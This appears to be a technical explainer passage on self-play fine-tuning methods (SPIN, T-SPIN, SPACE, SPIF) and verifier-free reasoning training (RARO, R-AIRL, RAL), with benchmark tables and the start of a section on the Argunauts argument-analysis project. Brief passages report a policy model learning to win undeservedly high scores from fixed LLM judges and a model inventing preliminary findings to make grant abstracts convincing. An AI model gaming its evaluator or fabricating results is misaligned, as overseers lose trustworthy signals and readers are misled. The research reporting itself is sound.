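The other fault that *Triplets Better Than Pairs* describes comes from the reference model. SPIN rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was under the previous model, whereas the model generates text according to probability alone. In the invented pair from the previous section, the demonstration earned the higher reward, but the model was still $e^{49}$ times as likely to write its old answer as the demonstration.

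The team found that in nearly half of the training samples during SPIN's second iteration, the demonstration had a higher reward than the model's answer but a lower log-probability. On average, the demonstrations were more likely than the model's answers in the first iteration and less likely in the next two.

Even if a model imitated the demonstrator perfectly, its own answer would be the more likely one in about half of all pairs, because its answers and the demonstrations would come from the same distribution. The average gap is better evidence of a problem than the figure of one half, because it should be zero for a perfect imitator and SPIN made it negative.

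Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence of a problem in SPIN's first iteration from Mistral 7B. The demonstrations' reward fell during training, and the gap between it and the reward of the model's own answers widened only because the latter fell faster. This is the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues studied in DPO.

### T-SPIN: three answers and no reference model

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* proposes T-SPIN, which replaces the opponent's penalty for drifting from the previous model with a bonus for entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers. If $c(x,y)$ is the main player's confidence that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is a demonstration, the best opponent gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{c(x,y)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. Setting $c=\alpha\log\pi$, where $\pi$ is the trained model, makes that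 model its own best opponent, as in SPIN, but without a reference model.

The loss also includes a third answer, $y_0$, which the original model wrote before self-play began:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}}=-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big)-w\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi(y'\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi(y_0\mid x)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the demonstration, $y'$ is the previous model's answer and $y_0$ is the original model's answer. The main part of the loss trains the model to raise the probability of $y$ relative to $y'$. The rest, which has a small weight $w$, does the same for $y'$ relative to $y_0$, and it still has an effect when $y'$ equals $y$. The team set α to 1 and $w$ to 0.1, except in the first iteration, where $w$ is 0 because $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model. The original answers need generating only once, and dropping the reference model frees about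 as much memory as the third answer takes up.

In the invented pair above, SPIN's loss has fallen to 0.29. T-SPIN's main term would still be 49, so training would keep raising the demonstration's probability at almost full strength. But log-probability also falls with length, and T-SPIN, unlike SimPO, doesn't correct for that, so it may train hardest on some demonstrations simply because they are long.

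The two-answer example from the previous section shows what the original answers add. The demonstrations contain A 80% of the time and the starting model writes it 20% of the time. If each iteration reached the minimum of T-SPIN's loss, the model would write A this often:

| Iteration | Without the original answers | With the original answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| First | 94% | 94% |
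| Second | 20% | 39% |
| Third | 94% | 85% |
| Fourth | 20% | 52% |
| Fifth | 94% | 79% |

The original answers damp the swings, but the model would eventually settle at about 68% rather than the demonstrations' 80%, because the entropy bonus favours an even split. Chen and colleagues proved that SPIN stops when the model matches the demonstrations, but the paper doesn't prove this for T-SPIN. Real training ends long before the minimum, so this may matter little in practice.

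The team's test without the original answers fits this explanation. Over the five iterations, the scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) were 36.2, 29.9, 39.0, 41.7 and 38.1. With the original answers, the score rose to 40.6 in the second iteration and stayed there. The averages after five iterations were 41.79 without the original answers and 43.47 with them. Another variant kept all three answers but restored the reference model, and it did worse than T-SPIN in every iteration.

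In one published example, the prompt asks for a thank-you card to an organisation that helped in a crisis. The original model generated ten questions about the organisation. After one iteration of T-SPIN, its response thanked three charities for their work after Hurricane Katrina. From the third iteration on, it produced a letter in the same form as the demonstration, with placeholders for the names.

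### 50,000 demonstrations against 200,000

The team ran SPIN and T-SPIN on the same 50,000 demonstrations and compared both with SFT on all 200,000. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks.

| Training | From the Zephyr SFT model | From Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.56 | 42.51 |
| SFT on 200,000 | 42.01 | 44.17 |
| SPIN, two iterations | 39.84 | 42.52 |
| SPIN, five iterations | 40.62 | 42.32 |
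| T-SPIN, two iterations | 42.56 | 43.32 |
| T-SPIN, four iterations | 43.23 | 44.90 |
| T-SPIN, five iterations | 43.47 | 45.02 |

In the Zephyr experiment, T-SPIN scored 42.56 after two iterations on 50,000 demonstrations, against 42.01 for SFT on all 200,000 and 40.65 for SFT on the same 50,000. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* concludes that T-SPIN can match SFT with a quarter of the data, but the Zephyr model had already trained on all 200,000 demonstrations before the experiment began, so T-SPIN's score does not come from a quarter of the data alone.

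T-SPIN's lead over SFT after two iterations also depends on one benchmark, IFEval. The starting model scored only 2.8 on it, which left a lot of room to improve, and T-SPIN reached 27.0 compared with 19.3 for SFT. On the other nine benchmarks, SFT was slightly ahead, at 44.5 to 44.3, and T-SPIN overtook it only after further iterations.

The SFT results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Two more epochs on UltraChat raised the Zephyr model's GSM8K score from 25.9 to 42.3 in these experiments, whereas Chen and colleagues saw it fall by about a point after one more epoch. The prompt format or the learning rate may explain the difference, but neither paper establishes the cause.

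Mistral 7B gives a cleaner test because it is a base model that had not been through SFT on these demonstrations. SPIN barely changed its average score, which peaked at 42.60 after one iteration and ended slightly below where it started. T-SPIN was still behind SFT after two iterations and overtook it in the fourth. Most of that iteration's gain came from IFEval, where T-SPIN rose from 26.3 to 36.5, but its final lead doesn't depend on IFEval. T-SPIN also finished ahead of SFT on GSM8K, at 45.9 to 43.7. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, T-SPIN fell from 41.3 to 38.5, while SFT rose to 42.1.

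This is reasonable evidence that 50,000 demonstrations can replace 200,000 if a developer runs several rounds of self-play. It doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from self-play, because the team reports no SFT run from Mistral on the same 50,000. Many of the other 150,000 may have added little. In Wang and colleagues' tests with the same base model, SFT performance levelled off as they went from 100,000 examples to 400,000, which was all 200,000 used twice.

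### SPACE: scoring each answer on its own

SPACE is the earlier repair by the same group. It uses noise contrastive estimation, an established method that learns a distribution by training a classifier to distinguish its samples from noise. In SPACE, the demonstrations are the samples and the model's own answers are the noise. The classifier takes one answer at a time and estimates the probability that it is a demonstration.

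If a pile of answers contains as many demonstrations as model answers, the true probability is $\pi_{\text{data}}/(\pi_{\text{data}}+\pi_t)$, which equals $\sigma(\log(\pi_{\text{data}}/\pi_t))$. SPACE puts the policy in the place of $\pi_{\text{data}}$, so that the classifier is correct exactly when the policy matches the demonstrations. With $r(y)=\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x))$, the loss is

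$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(y)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-r(y')\big)$$

SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. SPACE's loss depends on each of them, as the pairs from the earlier DPO example show:

| Demonstration's log-ratio | Own answer's log-ratio | SPIN loss at λ = 0.1 | SPACE loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −9 | 0.47 | 4.02 |

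SPIN assigns the same loss to the last two rows, while SPACE heavily penalises the bottom one, where the demonstration has become less likely. SPACE also handles identical answers better, because when $y$ and $y'$ are the same text, its loss is lowest if the policy leaves the probability of that text unchanged.

Wang and colleagues prove that the minimum of this loss matches the demonstrations, and that a model which already matches them will continue to do so. The second result is less of an advantage than they suggest, since Chen and colleagues had proved the same for SPIN. The first result is stronger than any of the results for SPIN. In the two-answer example, one ideal iteration of SPACE takes A from 20% to exactly 80%, with no constant λ to choose. Like the theorems on SPIN, this result assumes that the model can represent the demonstrations' distribution, and it doesn't account for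 each prompt having only one demonstration.

Five iterations of SPACE on 50,000 demonstrations raised Mistral 7B's average score from 48.42 to 52.43, while SPIN peaked at 49.33 and ended at 48.57. Starting from the Zephyr model, SPACE raised the average from 44.88 to 49.00. The demonstrations' reward now increased in the first iteration but stayed near zero in the next two, so the later iterations worked mainly by making the model's own answers less likely.

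SPACE and T-SPIN produce very similar models when they start from Mistral. After five iterations, the models score 46.0 and 45.9 on GSM8K, and they differ by less than a point on most of the other benchmarks in both papers. When the methods start from Zephyr, the only large difference is on IFEval, where T-SPIN reached 31.1 and SPACE reached 16.8.

On eight Nvidia H100 processors, each iteration took 0.83 hours to generate answers and 3.20 hours to train, or about 32 processor-hours in total. Five iterations take about 160 processor-hours, which cost roughly $320 at $2 per processor-hour. Wang and colleagues also tried three and seven model answers per demonstration. Using three raised the average score after the first iteration from 50.18 to 51.25, but that iteration took 90 processor-hours, while two ordinary iterations took 64 and reached 51.48. By the third iteration, the extra answers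 no longer helped.

### SPIF: limiting the reward

SPIF (self-play imitation fine-tuning) addresses a different weakness, which is that SPIN's loss doesn't cap the reward. In an ideal SPIN iteration, an answer's reward is, apart from a constant, the natural log of how many times as common it is among the demonstrations as in the model's output. If a demonstration is a million times as common, the log is 13.8. A few odd demonstrations can therefore have a large influence, which is a particular risk when they are no better than the model's own answers.

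SPIF penalises the square of the reward, on both demonstrations and model answers. Suppose an answer has probability $a$ among the demonstrations and $b$ under the model. The best reward maximises

$$a\left(r-\tfrac{c}{2}r^2\right)-b\left(r+\tfrac{c}{2}r^2\right)\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the reward stays between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. At $c=2$, the setting in the main experiments, an answer with probabilities of 80% and 20% gets a reward of 0.3, and the million-to-one answer gets 0.5. The penalty turns the game into minimising a chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance based on squared differences in probability.

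In practice, training uses squared error to pull the reward of each demonstration towards +0.5 and the reward of each model answer towards −0.5. A further term discourages large changes from the previous model. On Qwen3-4B, removing this term lowered the average score by 0.6 points.

The SPIF paper shows that SPIF's rewards are far smaller than SPIN's and its gradients steadier. This is partly because SPIF multiplies the log-ratio by 0.001, whereas SPIN usually multiplies it by 0.1. At 0.001, a demonstration reaches its target only if its log-probability rises by 500. That is impossible for most answers of a few hundred tokens, because a log-probability can't rise above zero. The targets therefore act more as a steady push than as a limit that training reaches.

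The team compared the self-play methods and SFT on the same 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations. The table gives average scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks of science, general knowledge and common sense, after three iterations of each self-play method.

| Model | Original | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
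| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |

SPIF scored highest on all three models, but its lead over SFT was only 1.8, 0.7 and 1.2 points. SPIN did no better than SFT on Qwen3-4B and barely better on the other two. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, SPIF gained about 0.3 points over SFT on both Qwen models. Its largest single gain was 2.7 points, on science questions with Qwen3-4B. Each score is an average over five random seeds, which makes small differences more believable, though the paper doesn't report how much scores varied between seeds.

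The gains in school mathematics were larger. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 85.7 after SFT and 88.6 after SPIF, and Mistral-7B scored 36.9 after SFT and 40.4 after SPIF. The scores after SPIN and SPACE were in between.

### Self-play as imitation

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* places all these methods in a framework from robotics called adversarial imitation learning. A robot that learns this way has recordings of an expert but no score for its own behaviour. One player therefore invents a score that separates the expert from the robot, and the other changes the robot's behaviour to raise that score. For language models, the game is

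$$\max_{r}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\psi(r)$$

where ψ is a penalty or limit on the reward. For a given policy, the best reward function separates the model's answers from the demonstrations as widely as ψ allows. The width of that separation measures the distance between the two distributions, and the choice of ψ decides which distance it is. The policy then changes to shrink the distance. Once the distributions match, no reward function can separate them and the distance is zero.

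The ceiling described in the previous section exists because nothing in the game rewards an answer for being better than the demonstrations. When the team ran SPIF for six iterations on Qwen3-4B, the average score rose, then levelled off after the third iteration. This is consistent with a ceiling but doesn't prove that the model had reached the demonstrator's level, since training can also stall before that.

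The paper also estimates how quickly the game approaches its solution. With a linear loss and rewards no larger than $R$, the remaining gap after $K$ iterations is at most proportional to $R^2/\sqrt{K}$. Halving the gap can therefore take four times as many iterations, and a smaller limit on the reward gives a better guarantee. A separate result for ordinary SPIN with λ of at least 1 is that each ideal iteration removes at least 1/λ of the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model, which is a fifth at λ = 5. This result doesn't cover the λ of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used for their first three iterations.

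The estimate for the game assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the demonstrator exactly and that the reward function can take its ideal form. A small model imitating a much larger one may meet neither condition. The guarantee also applies to an average over all the models that training produces, but a developer uses only the last one. The team leaves both problems open.

If each method minimises a different distance, the best choice may change during training. *IRIS* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that SPIN's distance suits a model far from the demonstrations, while SPIF's suits one close to them. Its method uses a family of distances with one adjustable constant, which is reset in every iteration according to the remaining gap between the model and the demonstrations. It reached an average of 44.57 on ten benchmarks after four iterations. With 26,000 demonstrations,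 it beat SFT with 200,000.

The ceiling depends on what the model imitates. The SPIF paper extends its analysis to iterative DPO, where the model moves towards a judge's preferences. The model can then write better answers than any demonstration, as long as the judge can recognise that they are better.

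## Learning to reason from expert answers without a verifier

SPIN and its successors train a model to write answers like an expert's, but experts often record only their conclusions. A pathologist's report may name the disease without mentioning the alternatives the pathologist ruled out. A model trained on such reports learns to state a diagnosis without learning the reasoning that leads to it.

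Developers usually teach reasoning through reinforcement learning with a verifier. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the traces that led to correct answers more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming. It does not extend naturally to fields such as law, healthcare, engineering and business, where no simple rule can check an answer (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, 2026).

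Without a verifier, a developer could try to make the expert's answer more likely after whatever reasoning the model writes. If $z$ is a reasoning trace, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z,y\mid x)$$

There are too many possible reasoning traces to sum over, so two methods from 2025, RARO and R-AIRL, instead learn a reward from the experts' work and then use it in reinforcement learning. Both build on adversarial imitation. RARO needs only the experts' answers, while R-AIRL also needs their reasoning.

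### RARO: a critic that compares answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, start from the formula behind DPO, which gives the best policy for any reward. They look for the reward whose best policy makes the experts' answers most likely. The mathematics leads to a simple rule: raise the reward of the experts' answers and lower the reward of the policy's. Their method, relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation (RARO), does this through a contest between the policy and a critic:

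1. The policy makes 16 attempts at a question, each with a reasoning trace and a final answer.
2. The critic sees the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers, but not the policy's reasoning. It writes its own reasoning, then picks the better answer or declares a tie.
3. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 if the critic picks the expert's.
4. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's.
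5. GRPO updates both roles by comparing each reward with the group's average.

The policy wins outright only when the critic picks the policy's answer as the expert's. A tie is the natural result when both answers are correct. The critic would score 0.5 on average by guessing between two equally good answers, so it does better to declare a tie unless its chance of picking the expert's answer is above 55%.

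Suppose four of the 16 attempts tie with the expert's answer, earning a reward of 0.6 each, and the other 12 lose and earn 0. The average reward is 0.15, so the four ties are 0.45 above average and the losses are 0.15 below. Training makes the reasoning traces that led to the four ties more likely, without showing the model any examples of good reasoning.

The policy and the critic are the same model with different prompts, and each training update mixes examples of both roles. Sharing the weights saves memory. It may also help the model learn, but the evidence for that is weak. On a mathematics test, the shared model scored 41.3% and two separate models scored 39.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

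Other parts of the design mattered more. Half of the critic's training pairs include old answers from the policy. Without them, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer recognised, until the critic called everything a tie and accuracy fell to 35.4%. The critic also called everything a tie when it had to judge without writing out its reasoning, and accuracy was 35.9%. When the critic judged each answer without an expert answer beside it, the rewards became noisier and accuracy was 36.9%.

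The critic often tries to solve the problem itself. In one published example, the two answers gave different values for a double integral, and the critic computed the integral and picked the answer that matched. For mathematics, the critic is prompted to pick the correct answer rather than the one an expert wrote, so RARO uses what the model already knows as well as the demonstrations.

### RARO's results on puzzles, mathematics and poems

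Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on three tasks. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers to make 24, and its 131,000 puzzles came with answers from GPT-5. DeepMath has about 103,000 mathematics problems, and the team used only the final answers. The third task, poetry writing, used about 40,000 published poems paired with prompts that GPT-5 wrote to fit them.

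The table gives the percentage of problems solved and, for poems, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poems, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT on the experts' answers | 40.7 | 35.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| SFT with reasoning the model wrote to fit the answers | 12.5 | 34.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
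| Iterative DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4 | 33.0 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded by the expert answer's probability | 2.2 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7 | 50.9 | 66.2 | not possible |

The iterative DPO runs are close to a test of SPIN because they started from the SFT model and used its answers as the rejected ones. They never beat SFT on Countdown or DeepMath. On Countdown, accuracy fell from 40.4% after the first round to 32.2% after the third, similar to the declines in other reruns of SPIN.

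RARO's advantage on Countdown depends on giving the model enough tokens to reason. With a limit of 256 tokens, it solved 33.1% of puzzles, fewer than the SFT model, which answers immediately and does not improve with a higher limit. RARO matched the SFT model at 512 tokens and reached 61.3% at 4,096. In its reasoning traces, the model tries one combination after another, notes whether each result is too high or too low, and stops when it reaches 24.

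Countdown suits a critic because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. On DeepMath, where checking can be as hard as solving, RARO improved the 7B model about 60% as much as training with a verifier did. In the ablation tests, the critic settled on a tie for about 70% of pairs. Since the 1.5B policy solved only 41% of the test problems, many of those ties probably included a wrong answer.

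Poetry writing is the only one of the three tasks with no right answer, so it is the closest to the fields RARO is meant for. The 7B model's poem won in 64 of 256 comparisons, against 15 for SFT. But the rewards swung up and down during training, and the wins reflect GPT-5's preferences, which are not the same as a reader's. The critic's reasoning was also much weaker for poems than for mathematics. In a published example, it describes one poem as having a "static and inventive feeling" and reaches a verdict that doesn't clearly follow from its comments.

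After training, the critic can also choose among the policy's answers. Cai and colleagues had the 7B model answer each DeepMath problem 16 times, then ran a knockout tournament in which the critic voted four times per match. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%, but each problem required 15 more answers and 60 critic judgements.

RARO needs much more compute than SFT or DPO. The 1.5B and 3B runs used 16 Nvidia H100 processors and the 7B runs used 32, whereas SFT and DPO used eight. A DeepMath step took 330 seconds, compared with 250 for reinforcement learning with a verifier. On 16 processors, every 300 steps would take 440 processor-hours and cost about $880 at $2 per processor-hour. RARO also needs more steps, because the critic has to be trained first. Every experiment used at least 40,000 demonstrations, so the results don't show how RARO would work with the few thousand that a specialist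 project may have.

### R-AIRL: learning from the experts' reasoning

When experts have written down their reasoning, a critic can learn to judge the steps as well as the answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces a method for this called reasoning adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (R-AIRL). Its critic is a language model with an extra layer that estimates, at any token, the probability $D$ that the reasoning so far is good. The reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which is positive when the critic estimates that the reasoning is more likely good than bad.

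The simplest way to train such a critic would be to label every expert trace good and every model trace bad. It could then learn to recognise the expert's style and ignore the reasoning. R-AIRL makes this harder by mixing the sources:

| | Good examples | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the expert | Original traces | Traces with deliberate errors |
| Written by the model | Traces that reach the expert's answer | Traces that reach a different answer |

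A program made the deliberate errors for school mathematics by changing numbers, flipping plus and minus signs, or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. ChatGPT wrote a plausible argument for each wrong option in the medical and general-knowledge questions.

Comparing the model's answers with the expert's was essential. A three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K was 31% when the labels depended only on who wrote the trace, and 56% when model traces that reached the expert's answer counted as good. Adding the deliberate errors barely changed accuracy, but it made the critic better at ranking attempts. Picking the best of 16 attempts added up to 18 points, compared with 8 before. Over these changes, the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54. With all the errors included, the correlation between reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

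The main experiments compared critics that scored only the last token, every 15th token or every token. MMLU-Pro is a harder, ten-option version of the MMLU knowledge test, and MedReason consists of medical exam questions. The last column shows results for reinforcement learning with a verifier that checks the final answer.

| Test and model | SFT on expert traces | R-AIRL, last token | R-AIRL, every token | Verifier |
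|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
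| MedReason, Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL with the last-token reward beat SFT in seven of the nine settings, but only the GSM8K gains are large. The other four gains, of 0.4 to 1.7 points, are within the margin of error. The table has no scores for the untrained models, so some of the lead on GSM8K may come from SFT making the models worse, as SFT on a weaker model's traces did in the financial experiments. On AIME, a set of much harder competition problems, both methods scored below 5%.

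Scoring every token gives the most detailed feedback but was unstable. Each of the critic's mistakes adds noise to the reward, and in some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not. The worst result was 38.4% for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, less than half the result with the last-token reward.

R-AIRL has to check whether the model's final answer matches the expert's, although Fanconi and colleagues present it as a method for developers who have no verifier. On numerical and multiple-choice questions, this check is much the same as a verifier. A developer who can match answers automatically could use the match itself as the reward, and training with a verifier's reward beat R-AIRL in all nine settings. If the expert's answer is a page of advice, R-AIRL has no simple way to label the model's attempts.

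The stronger reason to use R-AIRL is that its critic remains useful after training. When the critic chose the best of 16 attempts, accuracy improved in 26 of 27 settings. It can also help locate mistakes. The team inserted one error into each of a set of correct traces and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With Llama, the drop came within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance.

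R-AIRL also needs modest data and compute. Its medical experiments used about 7,000 training questions, and each run fitted on a single A100-class GPU because the team used LoRA and stored the model's weights at low precision.

### When a critic learns style instead of substance

A critic is rewarded for telling two sources apart, and it may be able to do that from length or phrasing alone. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to repair faulty Python programs, using 22,000 human repairs as demonstrations. Their critic labelled each repair as human or machine-written without reasoning about it. When the critic's label was the only reward, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but did not repair more programs correctly. Adding unit tests to the reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

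Damani and colleagues suggest that style is easier to learn than correctness because every demonstration shows style directly but only implies correctness. A similar problem arose with stories. A critic that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Training became steadier when the critic read short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead.

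*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) argues that such cues stop distinguishing the experts' answers from the model's if training continues. Suppose 90% of the experts' answers are short but only 10% of the model's are. A critic that looks only at length would give a short answer a 90% chance of being an expert's, so the model learns to write short answers. Once 90% of its answers are short too, that chance falls to 50%, and the critic has to find another difference. Eventually the remaining differences may be in substance.

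Reinforced adversarial learning (RAL) uses a separate critic that can be much larger than the policy. The critic sees one answer at a time and, without writing any reasoning, estimates the probability that it came from an expert. This estimate is the policy's only reward. In multiplying four-digit numbers, the policy reached 86% accuracy with a critic of 0.6 billion weights and 95% with one of four billion. Training with a verifier gave 94%, and SFT on the expert answers gave 0.5%. On a version of Countdown in which the model edits a small program, the policy reached 88% with the largest critic, which has 32 billion weights, and 86% with a verifier, though RAL trained for longer.

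These results are better than RARO's, and they show that a critic doesn't always have to write out its reasoning. But answers made of numbers and formulas vary little in style, so the critic may learn to judge substance sooner than it would with essays. SFT can also be the better choice. On converting a molecule's text code into its chemical formula, SFT scored 94.5%, RAL 81.6% and the verifier 67.9%.

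Bou and colleagues also tested RAL on open-ended writing. They trained a model with 32 billion weights, using a critic with 235 billion, to write abstracts for medical research grants from their titles alone. Biomedical researchers saw one real and one generated abstract and tried to pick the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the model before this training and 21–37% for three leading commercial models.

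The later abstracts had more coherent arguments, with hypotheses, aims and experiments that tested them. They also cited preliminary findings, which the model must have invented because it was given only a title. Real grant abstracts often cite such findings, so inventing them made the imitation more convincing. A critic that sees only the answer can't be used to check whether a reported result exists, so a developer in medicine or law would need a separate check on facts.

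If a critic's weights are fixed, the policy can learn which kinds of answers it overrates. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model that trained for long enough learned to get undeservedly high scores from much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. RARO, R-AIRL and RAL all keep training the critic, so it can learn to recognise new exploits as they appear.

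### One question under three methods

An invented question shows how RARO and R-AIRL differ from SPIN. A lease began on 1 March 2025. The tenant can leave 12 months after that date or two months after giving notice, whichever is later, and gave notice on 10 January 2026. When can the tenant leave? A lawyer answers 10 March 2026. The model makes two attempts. The first overlooks the notice period and answers 1 March, and the second answers 10 March in different words from the lawyer's.

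| | SPIN | RARO | R-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer supplies | The question and the lawyer's answer | The question and the lawyer's answer | The question, the answer and the lawyer's written reasoning |
| The attempt that answers 1 March | Rejected | Reward of 0 if the critic works out the date | Bad example |
| The attempt that answers 10 March | Also rejected | Reward of 0.6 for a tie | Good example |
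| Other bad examples | None | Answers from earlier in training | The lawyer's reasoning with an error, such as one month's notice |
| What the model can learn | To write answers like the lawyer's | To reason towards answers the critic can't tell from the lawyer's | To reason in steps the critic rates highly |

SPIN rejects both attempts. If the model also writes out its reasoning, SPIN trains against that too, because the lawyer's answer has none. RARO can reward the correct attempt only if the critic can compare the two dates itself or has learned to recognise such errors. R-AIRL relies less on its critic here because a program can match the dates, but it requires the lawyer to write down the reasoning.

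The quality of the expert's answers limits RARO in much the same way as it limits SPIN. RARO's critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, so if the policy's answers became recognisably better than the expert's, the critic would learn to identify the better answer as the policy's. The policy would then lose reward for surpassing the expert.

Self-play without any demonstrations has no such ceiling, but it needs another way to tell which answers are right. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a 2025 system that *SPADE* (2026) describes, one model invents programming problems and solves them, and running the code shows whether each solution is right. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) applies self-play to models that start from random weights. One model writes programs, and another learns to predict their output. With more compute, the second model became steadily better at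 predicting unseen real data. Neither approach could teach a model to read a lease as a lawyer does, because running a program can't show whether the reading is right.

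## Argunauts and StoicLLM: argument analysis and ethics from small datasets

Philosophers often disagree about a conclusion even after studying the same arguments, and few of them have written worked examples that a model could learn from. Four recent projects still trained models on philosophical or ethical material, three of them with fewer than 1,000 examples or ratings from experts.

### The Argdown notation

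Gregor Betz of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has taught argument analysis for more than 20 years. His project *Argunauts* trains open language models to do it. Analysing an argument means stating its premises and conclusion, including any premise the author left unsaid, and showing which claims support or attack which others. Betz has the models write their analyses in Argdown, a plain-text notation whose form a program can check. A small map of an invented debate would look like this:

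```
[Uniforms]: Schools should require uniforms.
  <+ Uniforms make intruders easier to spot.
  <- Uniforms cost families money.
```

The sign `<+` marks a claim that supports the one above it, and `<-` marks one that attacks it. Argdown can also set out a single argument step by step:

```
(1) Uniforms make intruders easier to spot.
(2) Whatever makes intruders easier to spot makes students safer.
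----
(3) Uniforms make students safer.
```

Hardly anyone arguing for uniforms would bother to say (2), but (3) doesn't follow without it.

Pre-training data contains very little Argdown. Betz searched GitHub and found 266 files with Argdown snippets, compared with 1.8 million for YAML, a common data format. Models also have no single correct analysis to learn, because an analyst should be faithful to the text and make its reasoning as sound as possible, and these aims conflict whenever the author argued badly.

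### What supervised fine-tuning damaged

Betz first used SFT to familiarise Llama 3.1 8B with the notation. *Argunauts Training Phase I* (2025) describes the million training examples. Half came from Tülu 3's general SFT data, which Betz included to protect the model's other skills. Programs assembled the rest from synthetic arguments and debates. Some of these were long conversations in which a user leads an assistant through an analysis, and the others were tasks such as completing or repairing an argument map. Training took 35 hours on two H100 processors, which would cost about $140 at $2 per processor-hour.

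The model learned the notation. On test questions like those in its training data, 44% of its maps had exactly the same structure as the reference map, compared with 1% for the original Llama. But after SFT, writing out its reasoning barely improved its answers. On LogiQA2, a logic test, doing so raised accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 15.5 points for the original model. Mixing in half a million general examples hadn't prevented this.

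In one conversation, Betz asked the model to set out an argument as premises and a conclusion, but it repeated the map it had just drawn, and did much the same when he insisted. In another, it listed one premise twice, apparently to match training examples with four premises.

### Self-play one line at a time

For the next phase, Betz wanted a small number of better demonstrations and a method that would not simply make the model memorise them. *Argunauts Training Phase II* (2025) explains his choice of SPIN, which trains the model to prefer each demonstration to its own answer. He expected SPIN to need about a tenth as much data as SFT, but Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that figure.

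The demonstrations came from Betz's teaching material and preprints, along with new analyses of classic philosophical arguments. There were well under 1,000 analyses, which he thought were too few even for SPIN, so he split them into lines. Given the beginning of an analysis, the model must produce the next line, so the four-line argument about uniforms would provide up to four examples. The split analyses and the Argdown documentation together provided more than 5,000 examples. Betz also added lines from the synthetic maps of the first phase and from a tutorial for Z3, a program that can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

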